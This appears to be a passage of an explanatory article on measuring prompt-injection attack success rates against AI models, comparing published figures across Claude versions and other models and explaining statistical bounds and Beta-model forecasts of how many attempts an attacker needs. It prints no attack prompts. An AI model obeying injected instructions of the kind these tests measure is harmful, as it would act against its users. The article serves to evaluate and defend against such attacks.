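In September, Anthropic reported that an attacker with ten attempts at each of 110 browser scenarios never succeeded against Fable 5.1 with its strongest safeguards on. Attempts at the same scenario have a lot in common, so it is safer to calculate the upper limit on the success rate from the number of scenarios, which gives 2.7% of scenarios. Treating all 1,100 attempts as independent would give 0.27% per attempt.

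### Developers' figures by number of attempts

Some developers now publish success rates for more than one attempt. Gray Swan's prompt-injection test uses attacks from public contests, and Anthropic's September figures cover 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from an earlier Gray Swan test of a model released in November 2025:

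| Model | Figures published | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.7% | 33.6% | not given | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5 | September 2026 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | not given |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | not given |

In the September results, 15 attempts raised the success rate about 10- to 12-fold, not far below the 15-fold maximum. Successes must therefore have been spread over many cases with a small p, and more attempts would probably have kept raising the rate. For Opus 4.5, if every case had the same p of 4.7% and attempts were independent, the success rate would have been 38% after ten attempts, close to the measured figure, and 99% after 100. The measured rate after 100 attempts was lower because the easy cases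 had run out.

Among models from developers other than Anthropic, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate in the September comparison, at 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic's models ran with its general blocking filters but without those specific to prompt injection. The other models ran as their developers offer them, including any safeguards.

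The rates also depend on the version of the test. The July figure for Opus 5 was 2.0% after 15 attempts. Anthropic gave a figure of 4.8% for the same model in September, after the test had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

Models that operate a computer through its screen have been tested in longer runs. In the February figures that VentureBeat reported for Claude Opus 4.6, attacks succeeded within 200 attempts at rates of 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These rates correspond to 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14. The September test of Fable 5.1 also had 14 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Attacks succeeded in two scenarios, with or without the probes.

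That looks like a large improvement, although the attacker and scenarios may have changed. Only two of the 2,800 attempts without probes succeeded (0.07%), but those attempts covered just 14 scenarios. The 95% confidence interval for the share of similar scenarios in which an attack would succeed is therefore wide, from about 2% to 43%.

### Forecasts from small tests

Testers can make fewer attempts by extrapolating from a small test, as Feng and colleagues did with the Beta model. Their forecasts of the success rate after 1,000 attempts were off by an average of 2.3 percentage points with 50 attempts per request and 1.3 points with 200. Using 40 requests instead of 159 raised the average error from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

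The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs. In three cases, Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to predict how many it would take for 95% of requests to succeed. They predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These errors, all under 20%, are small enough to judge whether a limit of 100 or 10,000 attempts would make a difference.

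These forecasts require some successful attempts. If every attempt at every request fails, the best-fitting Beta curve sets p to zero for all requests and predicts that no number of attempts will succeed. Testers of the most resistant models can then use only the rule of three.

The method also assumes that attempts are independent and that the requests, each request's p, the attacker, the model and the judge stay the same. A change of attacker can make a forecast useless. In the 40 coding scenarios, Gray Swan's weaker automated attacker succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Opus 5, while the stronger one, which had trained for longer on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93%.
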